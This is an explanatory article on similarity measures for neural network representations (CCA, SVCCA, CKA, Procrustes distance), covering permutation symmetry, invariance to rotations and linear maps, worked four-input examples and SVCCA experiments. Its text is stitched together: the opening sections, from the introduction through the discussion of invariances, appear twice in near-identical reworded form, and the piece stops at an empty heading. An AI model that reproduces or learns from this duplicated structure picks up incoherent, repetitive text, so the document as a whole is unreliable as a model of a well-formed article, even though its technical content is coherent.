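# SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance: what they measure in neural network representations, and why they cannot show which units match

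## Comparing two networks by their responses to the same inputs

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), CKA (centered kernel alignment) and Procrustes distance measure how similar two neural networks are internally. A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A unit is one entry in that list, either a single neuron in an ordinary layer or one channel in a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image. To compare two networks, a researcher gives both the same inputs, records the activations at a chosen layer of each, and computes a score from the two records.

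Researchers often use these measures to compare networks that have the same architecture and training data but different seeds, the random numbers that fix a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. A high SVCCA or CKA score, or a small Procrustes distance, is evidence that the two networks arrange the inputs similarly. These measures cannot show whether any particular unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, because they stay the same when a rotation mixes a layer's units together.

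### Why compare seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design, each from a different random starting point. Their accuracies on the ImageNet photographs ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Networks with such similar accuracies could have learned largely the same features or quite different ones that worked equally well. If units in separate networks correspond, matching them might make it possible to average the networks' weights, which otherwise works badly. If the networks differ, combining several of them might improve performance.

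A further reason comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, often fewer than half of these features recur when someone retrains the autoencoder with a new seed, which limits how far one can trust claims about individual features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that some of the unstable features reflect low-dimensional structure that does recur, though each autoencoder divides it up differently. These studies vary the autoencoder's seed, not that of the model under study, but the same distinction between a shared space and shared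 axes applies to comparisons of whole networks.

Whole networks also vary with the seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) plots one layer's activations for many pretraining runs that differ only in seed. The plots diverge early in pretraining and stay different. They are qualitative, and their axes are refitted at each checkpoint, so some of the visible difference may be a difference in axes. Anyone designing a numerical measure has to decide how much of that difference to count.

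Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, observe that popular similarity measures often disagree on whether networks that differ only in initialisation learn similar representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the related point, about models of proteins, molecules and materials, that a conclusion from a single similarity score reflects only one criterion, applied at one scale and under one protocol.

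### From a layer to a matrix

Suppose a researcher runs *n* inputs through a network and looks at a layer with *p* units. The representation matrix X is the table of results, with one row per input and one column per unit. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the activation of unit *j* on input *i*. A row therefore holds the whole layer's response to one input, and a column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. (Some papers lay the table on its side, with units as rows, which changes the look of the formulas and nothing else.)

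Most analyses then centre the columns by subtracting each column's mean, so that only each unit's variation across inputs remains. Ding and colleagues also divide the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which removes the overall scale.

There are two ways to read such a table geometrically. The first treats each row as a point in a space with *p* axes, one per unit, so that the layer becomes a cloud of *n* points. The second treats each column as a vector with *n* coordinates. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses this second reading, in which a unit is its vector of responses over the dataset and a layer is the subspace those vectors span, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. CKA and Procrustes distance are easiest to picture with the cloud of points, and SVCCA with the subspace.

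Convolutional layers need an extra decision, because their output for each image is a three-dimensional array of height, width and channels. Raghu and colleagues describe two options:

- When comparing the same layer in two networks, one can keep a column for each channel and give every position in every image its own row. A 16-by-16 layer with 64 channels, run on 1,000 images, then gives a matrix of 256,000 rows and 64 columns.
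- When comparing different layers, whose positions need not line up, one can flatten the array so that every combination of position and channel gets a column. The same layer then gives 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) uses handwritten digits to show that a rotation-invariant distance on flattened arrays does not distinguish images with scrambled pixels from intact ones. Keeping one column per channel avoids this problem and takes much less computation.

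Whatever the layout, the same row in two networks' representation matrices corresponds to the same input, but the columns have no such built-in correspondence.

### Why unit 17 has no default partner

Take a network with one hidden layer of *p* units between input and output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write such a network as a sum with one term per hidden unit:

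f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₚσ(wₚ·x + bₚ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit *j*, and aⱼ holds its outgoing weights to the output. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Swapping units 17 and 203, along with their weights and biases, only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the total stays the same for every input.

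*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) states the same fact with matrices. Leave out the biases and write the network as f(x) = Aσ(Wx). A permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders the hidden units. Replace W by PW and A by APᵀ. Because σ acts on each unit separately and in the same way, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it, so σ(PWx) = Pσ(Wx). The new network therefore computes

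APᵀσ(PWx) = APᵀPσ(Wx) = Aσ(Wx),

where the last step holds because Pᵀ undoes P.

The argument also applies to deeper networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) explains that one can reorder the units in each hidden layer independently, provided that one reorders the next layer's incoming weights to match, and that the same applies to the channels of a convolutional network. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's, restrict this freedom somewhat. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, require layers linked in this way to share one reordering.

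A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which compute the same function. For 512 units, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits. Standard initialisation draws the weights of every unit in a layer from the same distribution, so no ordering is more likely than another. If unit 17 in one network responds to vertical edges, and a second network has such a unit, that unit is as likely to be number 203 as number 17. Subtracting one representation matrix from the other, column by column, would therefore compare unrelated units. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix X and its reordered copy XP, which are intuitively identical, but the ordinary distance between them is almost never zero.

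### What a measure leaves out of account

A usable measure must therefore be invariant to the order of the units, meaning that reordering them doesn't change the score. More generally, a measure *s* is invariant to a set of transformations if s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for every A and B in the set, so transforming either network's matrix leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that such a measure cannot distinguish X from XA, because it gives the pair the same score as X compared with itself. This is useful when A is an arbitrary relabelling, but it loses information when A changes something of interest.

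Three sets of transformations matter here, and each contains the one before.

**Permutations** reorder the columns. Each unit survives intact and only its position changes.

**Rotations**, which here include reflections, multiply X by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity. Each new column is usually a mix of the old ones, but the distances and angles between inputs do not change. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, so permutations are a special case of rotations. For *p* = 2, there are only two permutations but infinitely many rotations.

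**Invertible linear maps** multiply X by any matrix A that has an inverse. They can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so distances and angles may change. The subspace spanned by the columns stays the same, because each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones and vice versa. These maps include every rotation Q, since Qᵀ undoes it.

A measure that is invariant to a larger set of transformations counts more pairs of networks as perfectly alike. Williams and colleagues define a family of distances, each of which is the smallest distance between two matrices that can be reached by applying an allowed transformation to one of them. Allowing rotations rather than only permutations can shrink this distance but never increase it.

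Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues favoured invariance to all invertible linear maps. The argument for this is that the next layer first multiplies its input by weights, which can absorb the inverse of any such map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected that stretching a representation affects training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks from different initialisations also develop similar directions of large variance, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this similarity. Kornblith and colleagues recommended invariance to rotations and to uniform rescaling of the whole matrix, and noted that invariance to rotations implies the necessary invariance to permutations.

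Invariance to rotations covers much more than permutations of units, though. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which linear maps applied just before a nonlinearity can be reproduced by a linear map after it. For the sigmoid function, only permutations qualify, while ReLU also allows a positive rescaling of each unit. All invertible maps qualify only if there is no nonlinearity. They tested this on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They transformed the incoming weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The networks recovered much better from a random permutation with rescaling than from a random rotation. The next layer can undo a rotation applied after the nonlinearity, but it generally can't preserve the network's function if the rotation comes before. Invariance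 to permutations follows from how networks are built, but invariance to all rotations is a further decision about what to disregard, and I think the whole question of matching units depends on that decision.

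## Comparing two networks by their responses to the same inputs

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), CKA (centered kernel alignment) and Procrustes distance measure how similar the internal representations of two neural networks are. A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A unit is one entry in that list, either a neuron in an ordinary layer or a channel in a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image. To compare two networks, a researcher feeds both the same inputs, records the activations at a chosen layer of each, and computes a score from the two records.

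Researchers often use these measures on networks that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights and the order of its training data. Networks trained from different seeds end up with different weights. A high SVCCA or CKA score, or a small Procrustes distance, can be evidence that two networks arrange the inputs in a similar way. It does not show that any particular unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, because a rotation can mix a layer's units together without changing the scores.

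### Why compare seeds

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. Their accuracies on ImageNet ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Networks with such similar accuracies could have learned largely the same features or different ones that worked equally well. Knowing which is true would also have practical uses. If units in separate networks correspond, aligning them might make it possible to average the networks' weights, which otherwise works badly. If the networks differ, combining several of them might improve performance.

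Much of interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, uses sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, retraining an autoencoder with a new random seed often recovers fewer than half of the same features, which limits how far claims about individual features can be trusted. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds that the unstable features still reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs, and that each autoencoder divides this structure up differently. These studies vary the seed of the autoencoder, not of the model under study, but the same distinction between a shared space and shared axes arises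 when comparing whole networks.

Whole networks also vary with the seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) plots one layer's activations for many pretraining runs that differ only in seed. The plots diverge early in pretraining and stay different. They are qualitative, and their axes are fitted separately at each checkpoint, so some of the visible difference may come from the axes. Measuring the difference numerically requires choosing how much of it to count.

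Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) observe in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that popular similarity measures often disagree on whether networks that differ only in initialisation learn similar representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly argues that, for models of proteins, molecules and materials, a conclusion drawn from a single similarity score depends on one criterion, one scale and one protocol.

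### From a layer to a matrix

Suppose a researcher runs *n* inputs through a network and looks at a layer with *p* units. The representation matrix X is the table of results, with one row per input and one column per unit. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the activation of unit *j* on input *i*. A row therefore holds the whole layer's response to one input, and a column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. (Some papers lay the table on its side, with units as rows, which changes the look of the formulas and nothing else.)

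Most analyses then centre each column by subtracting its mean, which removes the unit's average activity and leaves only its variation across inputs. Ding and colleagues also divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to remove its overall scale.

We can picture each row of such a table as a point in a space with *p* axes, one per unit, so that the layer is a cloud of *n* points. We can also picture each column as a vector with *n* coordinates. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) takes this second approach. It defines a unit as its vector of responses over the dataset, and a layer as the subspace those vectors span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. CKA and Procrustes distance are easiest to picture with the cloud of points, while SVCCA is easiest to picture with the subspace.

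Comparing convolutional layers requires an extra decision about how to arrange the data, because the output for each image is a three-dimensional array of height, width and channels. When comparing the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues use one column per channel and one row for every position in every image. A 16-by-16 layer with 64 channels, run on 1,000 images, then yields 256,000 rows and 64 columns. When comparing different layers, whose positions need not line up, they flatten the array so that every combination of position and channel gets a column. The example layer would then have 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) shows with handwritten digits that distances on flattened arrays can treat images with scrambled pixels as equivalent to intact ones. Keeping one column per channel avoids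 this and takes much less computation.

Whatever the layout, the rows of two representation matrices correspond by construction, so row 5 holds the response to the same input in both networks. The columns have no such built-in correspondence.

### Why unit 17 has no default partner

Take a network with one hidden layer of *p* units between input and output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write such a network as a sum with one term per hidden unit:

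f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₚσ(wₚ·x + bₚ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of unit *j*, and aⱼ contains its outgoing weights to the output. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If units 17 and 203 swap positions, each keeping its weights and bias, two terms of the sum trade places and the total stays the same for every input.

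*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) states the same fact with matrices. Leave out the biases and write the network as f(x) = Aσ(Wx). A permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders the hidden units. Replace W by PW and A by APᵀ. Because σ acts on each unit separately and in the same way, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it, so σ(PWx) = Pσ(Wx). The new network therefore computes

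APᵀσ(PWx) = APᵀPσ(Wx) = Aσ(Wx),

where the last step holds because Pᵀ undoes P.

The argument also applies to deeper networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) explains that one can reorder the units in every hidden layer, or the channels in a convolutional network, if one reorders the next layer's incoming weights to match. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's, restrict this freedom somewhat. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) require the linked layers to share one reordering.

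A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which compute the same function. For 512 units, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits. Standard initialisation makes them all equally likely, since it draws the weights of every unit in a layer from the same distribution. So if unit 17 in one network responds to vertical edges, the corresponding unit in the second network, if there is one, is as likely to be number 203 as number 17. Subtracting one representation matrix from the other, column by column, would compare unrelated units. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix X and its reordered copy XP, which are intuitively identical, but the ordinary distance between them is almost never zero.

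### What a measure leaves out of account

A usable measure must therefore give the same score whatever order the units come in. This is a kind of invariance. A measure *s* is invariant to a set of transformations if applying them to either network's matrix leaves the score unchanged, so that s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for every A and B in the set. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that such a measure cannot distinguish X from XA, because it gives the pair the same score as X compared with itself. This is desirable if A is an arbitrary relabelling, but it loses information if A changes something of interest.

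The smallest set of transformations that matters here is the permutations, which reorder the columns of X and leave each unit intact. Rotations form a larger set. A rotation multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q (QᵀQ is the identity), and here the term includes reflections. Each new column is in general a mixture of the old ones, but the distances and angles between inputs do not change. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, so permutations are special cases of rotations. Two units have only two permutations, but they can be rotated by any angle.

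Rotations are in turn a subset of the invertible linear maps, which multiply X by any matrix A that has an inverse. These maps can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so they may change distances and angles. They preserve the subspace that the columns span, because each old column is a weighted sum of the new ones.

When a measure is invariant to a larger set of transformations, more pairs of networks count as perfectly alike. Williams and colleagues define a family of distances, each measured after applying to one matrix the allowed transformation that brings it closest to the other. Widening the allowed set from permutations to rotations can shrink the distance but never increase it.

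Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues favoured invariance to all invertible linear maps, because a following linear layer could reverse any such map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected that stretching affects training because, even in linear models, gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks from different initialisations also develop similar directions of large variance, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this similarity. Kornblith and colleagues recommended invariance to rotations and to uniform rescaling of the whole matrix, and noted that invariance to rotations includes the necessary invariance to permutations.

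Invariance to permutations follows from a network's architecture, but invariance to all rotations is a further choice by the researcher about what to disregard. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which linear maps applied just before a nonlinearity can be reproduced by a linear map after it. For the sigmoid function, only permutations qualify. For ReLU, each unit may also be rescaled by a positive factor. All invertible maps qualify only where there is no nonlinearity. In small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, they transformed the incoming weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the data). A random permutation with rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did. The next layer can undo a rotation applied after the nonlinearity, but it cannot in general undo one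 applied before it.

CCA, SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance all ignore rotations, so they can be called "rotation-invariant measures". CCA, the older statistical method inside SVCCA, is invariant to every invertible linear map and so compares only subspaces. SVCCA discards the directions of least variance before comparing subspaces. Stretching can change which directions are kept, so Kornblith and colleagues list SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear maps only if the retained subspace stays the same. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, omit this condition when they call SVCCA invariant to affine transformations (linear maps plus a constant shift). CKA and Procrustes distance compare how the inputs are arranged within the subspace, including how far apart they are.

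### Four small matrices

An example with four inputs and two units is small enough to check by hand. The original network's units have the columns x1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and x2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. Both columns have mean zero. Three altered copies each apply one kind of transformation:

- The swapped copy has columns (x2, x1), a permutation.
- The rotated copy has columns ((x1 + x2)/√2, (x2 − x1)/√2), a rotation by 45 degrees.
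- The stretched copy has columns (3x1, x2), an invertible linear map that is not a rotation.

Each cell below gives the activations of the first and second unit on one input, with 1/√2 rounded to 0.71.

| Input | Original | Swapped | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, −0.71) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.71) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
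| 4 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.71, 0) | (−1.5, −0.5) |

The original's four inputs plot as the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The swapped copy is the same square reflected across its diagonal, and the rotated copy is the same square standing on one corner. In all three, inputs 1 and 2 are 1 apart, and inputs 1 and 4 are √2 apart. The stretched copy is a rectangle three times as long as it is wide, so inputs 1 and 4 are √10, or about 3.16, apart. All four matrices span the same subspace.

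Comparing units gives a different result from comparing distances. In the original, each unit responds to every input with the same strength, and only the sign varies. The first unit of the rotated copy responds to inputs 1 and 4 but not to the other two. No unit in the original does this, even though the rotated copy is still a square. The stretched copy is no longer a square, but its units still match the original's, since its first unit is the original's first unit scaled up. In a ReLU network, the original and the stretched copy could even come from networks that compute the same function, because tripling a unit's incoming weights and bias and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the function unchanged.

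### From matching units to comparing shapes

In 2015 Li and colleagues paired individual units across networks by the correlation of their responses. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which compares subspaces instead. To illustrate why, they compared two small networks trained from different initialisations on a toy regression task. The most active units looked quite different, but the leading directions that SVCCA found were almost identical up to sign. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA to keep the information about scale that CCA discards. In 2021 Ding and colleagues argued for using Procrustes distance, a classical method, and Williams and colleagues placed it in a family of distances that also includes one-to-one matching of units.

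## How CCA and SVCCA compare subspaces

Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936 as a method for relating two sets of measurements of the same subjects. When researchers apply it to neural networks, the subjects are the inputs, and each set of measurements contains the responses of one layer's units.

After centring, the cosine of the angle between two units' columns is the correlation between their responses. The same holds for weighted sums of units, which are the vectors that make up a layer's subspace. CCA finds the pair of vectors, one from each network's subspace, with the smallest angle between them. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. CCA then repeats the search among vectors uncorrelated with those already found to get the second canonical correlation, and continues until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

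For example, if the subspaces are two different planes through the origin in three dimensions, they share a line, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The second is the cosine of the angle between the planes, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and about 0.87 if they are 30 degrees apart.

### Canonical correlations from orthonormal bases

If no unit in either layer is a weighted sum of the others, we can write X = Q_X R_X, where R_X is invertible and the columns of Q_X are an orthonormal basis for the layer's subspace, meaning they have length 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. We can write Y = Q_Y R_Y in the same way.

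Any weighted sum Xw equals Q_X a, where a = R_X w. Because R_X is invertible, choosing the weights w amounts to choosing a. Multiplying by Q_X also preserves length, so it is enough to consider vectors a and b of length 1. The correlation between a weighted sum from each network is then

corr(Xw, Yv) = (Q_X a)ᵀ(Q_Y b) = aᵀMb, where M = Q_XᵀQ_Y.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let c = Uᵀa and d = Vᵀb, which also have length 1. The correlation becomes

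ρ₁c₁d₁ + ρ₂c₂d₂ + …

This sum is at most ρ₁, which it reaches when c and d both put all their weight on the first coordinate. The next pair must be uncorrelated with the first, which rules out that coordinate, so the new maximum is ρ₂, and so on. The canonical correlations are therefore the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which are the same as those of its transpose Q_YᵀQ_X.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits Björck and Golub (1973) with the geometric version of this result, in which each canonical correlation is the cosine of a principal angle between the two subspaces. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review of the method, states the result as a theorem that any two subspaces have orthonormal bases in which each vector of one basis is correlated with at most one vector of the other. CCA therefore produces a one-to-one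 matching, but between directions it constructs, each of which may mix every unit in the layer.

The derivation also shows why CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps. If A is invertible, the columns of XA span the same subspace as the columns of X, and every orthonormal basis of that subspace has the form Q_X O for some orthogonal matrix O. Replacing Q_X with Q_X O turns M into OᵀM, which has the same singular values.

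### From many correlations to one score

If layer X has *p* units and layer Y has at least as many, they have *p* canonical correlations. Raghu and colleagues summarise these by their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p. Kornblith and colleagues also consider the mean square, (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p, and show that it equals the fraction of the variance in Q_X that a linear regression on Y explains.

The mean correlation and the mean squared correlation can differ. If five of ten correlations are 1 and the rest are 0, both summaries are 0.5. If all ten are 0.5, the mean is still 0.5 but the mean square is 0.25. For the same mean, the mean square is lower when a moderate resemblance is spread over many directions. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) instead adds up the correlations after applying Fisher's z-transform, which grows without limit as a correlation approaches 1. This sum has no fixed maximum and depends heavily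 on the few best-aligned directions.

The four small matrices from the previous section are easy to score because the original's columns, x1 and x2, are already orthonormal. A fifth matrix, added for contrast, has columns x1 and x3, where x3 = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 is uncorrelated with both x1 and x2.

| Compared with the original | Rows of Q_XᵀQ_Y | Canonical correlations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 1 |
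| Rotated | (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Stretched | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Columns x1 and x3 | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

CCA gives all three copies a perfect score of 1. The factor of 3 in the stretched copy disappears when its columns are scaled to length 1. The rotated copy scores 1 even though neither of its units matches a unit of the original. The fifth matrix shares a unit with the original but scores only 0.5, and it would still score 0.5 if a rotation mixed that unit with x3.

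### Why SVCCA discards directions first

SVCCA adds one step before CCA. The full procedure is:

1. Centre the columns of each matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ. The columns of U are orthonormal directions over the inputs, in order of how much of the layer's variance they carry.
2. Keep the smallest number of leading directions that together account for 99% of the variance.
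3. Compute the canonical correlations between the two sets of kept directions. These directions are already orthonormal, so this only requires the singular values of one matrix product.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

Implementations differ on what "99% of the variance" means. The variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, and *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) applies the threshold to these squares. In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues instead sum the singular values themselves, which gives low-variance directions more weight and keeps more of them. Two papers that report SVCCA at 99% may therefore have compared subspaces of different sizes.

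Raghu and colleagues drop low-variance directions before applying CCA because they regard many of these directions in a trained network as noise. CCA scales every direction to length 1, so a direction along which the activations barely vary counts as much as the direction of greatest variance. Suppose that two layers each have 200 dimensions, of which 50 are common to both and the other 150 are faint noise, uncorrelated between the layers. The mean canonical correlation is 50/200, or 0.25, but it rises to 1 if truncation removes the noise.

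The SVCCA paper gives an example with three subspaces. A has 50 dimensions, while B and C each have 200, including the 50 in A. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B but useful directions in C. CCA gives A and B the same correlations as A and C, although A captures everything important in B and only a quarter of C. After truncation, B shrinks to about 50 dimensions and C stays at 200, so their sizes now differ. But SVCCA's average is still the same for both comparisons, because it runs over the smaller subspace, which has 50 dimensions each time. To show the difference, researchers have to report the number of kept directions along with the score.

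Truncation also has numerical benefits. *SEIS* (2026), which calls the 99% cut standard practice, warns that CCA on raw high-dimensional activations often yields unstable directions. Scaling a nearly constant direction up to length 1 also magnifies any error in it. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives another reason to truncate. When the dimensions of two subspaces add up to more than the number of inputs, the subspaces must overlap, and some correlations equal 1 whatever the networks have learned. This happens with the small matrices above. Centred columns with four entries lie in a three-dimensional space, where two planes always share a line, so the first canonical correlation in the table had to be 1.

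As noted earlier, truncation costs SVCCA its full invariance to linear maps. The fifth matrix, with columns x1 and x3, shows how large the effect can be. Its score against the original is 0.5 under both CCA and SVCCA. Now multiply x1 by 10. It then carries 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA drops x3. What remains lies entirely within the original's subspace, and the score rises to 1. If we multiply x3 by 10 instead, SVCCA drops x1, and the score falls to 0. CCA gives 0.5 throughout. (If the threshold applied to the singular values without squaring them, these jumps would require a factor of 99.)

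In practice the effect can be much smaller. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel of a layer separately, so it is a linear map of this kind plus a constant. Raghu and colleagues found nearly perfect SVCCA similarity between batch normalisation layers and the layers just before them. They attribute the slight shortfall to a change in which directions account for 99% of the variance.

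Rotations do not cause this problem, because they leave U and the singular values unchanged. Raghu and colleagues use this to speed up the calculation for flattened convolutional layers, which have too many columns for the ordinary method. They apply a Fourier transform to each channel, which acts as a rotation (with complex numbers) and so doesn't affect the canonical correlations. If the dataset contains every shifted version of each image and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, directions at different frequencies are then uncorrelated. For a 16-by-16 layer with 64 channels, the calculation splits into 256 blocks of 64 columns instead of using all 16,384 columns at once.

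According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), two representations are similar under SVCCA when their high-variance subspaces are linearly aligned. Within those subspaces, every direction counts equally, regardless of how much variance it explains.

### What Raghu and colleagues found with SVCCA

In the toy regression task mentioned earlier, networks with four fully connected hidden layers must output four simple functions of a single input number. Raghu and colleagues plotted responses from the last hidden layer, which has 200 units, as curves over the dataset. The curves for the most active units differed between the two networks, while those for the leading SVCCA directions were nearly identical.

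This is good evidence that two networks can have similar subspaces even when their units look different. It is weaker evidence that the units themselves don't correspond, because the plot shows each network's most active units rather than the best match for each unit. CCA also chooses its directions to be as correlated as possible, so some resemblance between the curves is guaranteed. In a more convincing test, the researchers projected the layer's activations onto the top 2, 6, 15 and 30 SVCCA directions, discarding the rest, and looked at the network's output. With 30 directions, the output looked very similar to the output with all 200 units, so the network evidently uses the directions it shares with the other network.

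To measure this more carefully, they trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations and applied SVCCA to corresponding layers. For various values of *k*, they projected one layer's output onto its top *k* directions, passed the result through the rest of the network without retraining, and recorded the accuracy. In a fully connected layer with 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. For comparison, they kept either *k* random units or the *k* most active ones, and both choices needed far more than 25 units to do as well.

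Raghu et al. also tested whether a few units could represent the useful directions. After projecting a layer onto its top *k* directions, they projected it again onto the units most important to those directions. Even 100 units did not preserve the accuracy achieved with 20 directions. They inferred that a direction is spread over at least five units on average.

So most of what this layer contributes to classification fits into a small subspace whose axes are not the units. The experiment doesn't establish that these directions are useful because both networks have them. Both comparisons were with individual units, so the advantage of SVCCA's directions might come simply from combining many units into directions of high variance. A fairer comparison would use the leading singular directions of one network alone. The compression experiments also give some reason for doubt. In these, full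 layers were replaced with projections onto SVCCA directions, found either by comparing two initialisations or by comparing a layer with the network's own final outputs. The second method worked better, shrinking each of the last five layers to 35% of its size with little loss of accuracy, and directions that predict the output need not be the ones that recur most closely across seeds.

The same paper used SVCCA to follow layers through training, and reports that those nearest the input settle first.

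### When a layer has as many units as there are inputs

Kornblith and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to every measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps, whichever summary it uses. Let X and Y be *n* × *p* matrices of rank *n*, which requires at least as many units as inputs. If a measure *s* satisfies s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) whenever A is invertible, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

The proof consists of finding an invertible A that turns X into Y. When p = n, both matrices are square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y works. When p > n, X has too few rows to be square. Add p − n further rows, chosen as a basis for the vectors that are orthogonal to every existing row. The enlarged matrix X′ is square and invertible. Enlarge Y to Y′ in the same way and set A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the first *n* rows of this equation read XA = Y. Therefore

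s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The geometric reason is that *n* linearly independent columns span the whole *n*-dimensional space. All layers with that many independent columns therefore have the same subspace, and a measure that depends only on the subspace cannot distinguish them. CCA gives any two such layers a similarity of 1, whether they are trained, untrained or filled with random numbers. Centring the columns removes one dimension, so *n* − 1 linearly independent centred columns are enough. In the four-input example, a third independent unit in each network would guarantee a perfect score.

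Layers often exceed this limit. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are images in the training set, so a meaningful CCA score would need more images than the network was trained on. Flattening the 16-by-16 layer with 64 channels gave 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns. Using one column per channel instead gives 256,000 rows and only 64 columns, which avoids the problem for layers like this one. The theorem doesn't apply to SVCCA, because truncation breaks the invariance that the theorem assumes, but SVCCA avoids the problem only if it keeps few directions compared with the number of inputs. Even well below the limit, a small sample inflates CCA scores by chance.

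### Weighting directions instead of dropping them

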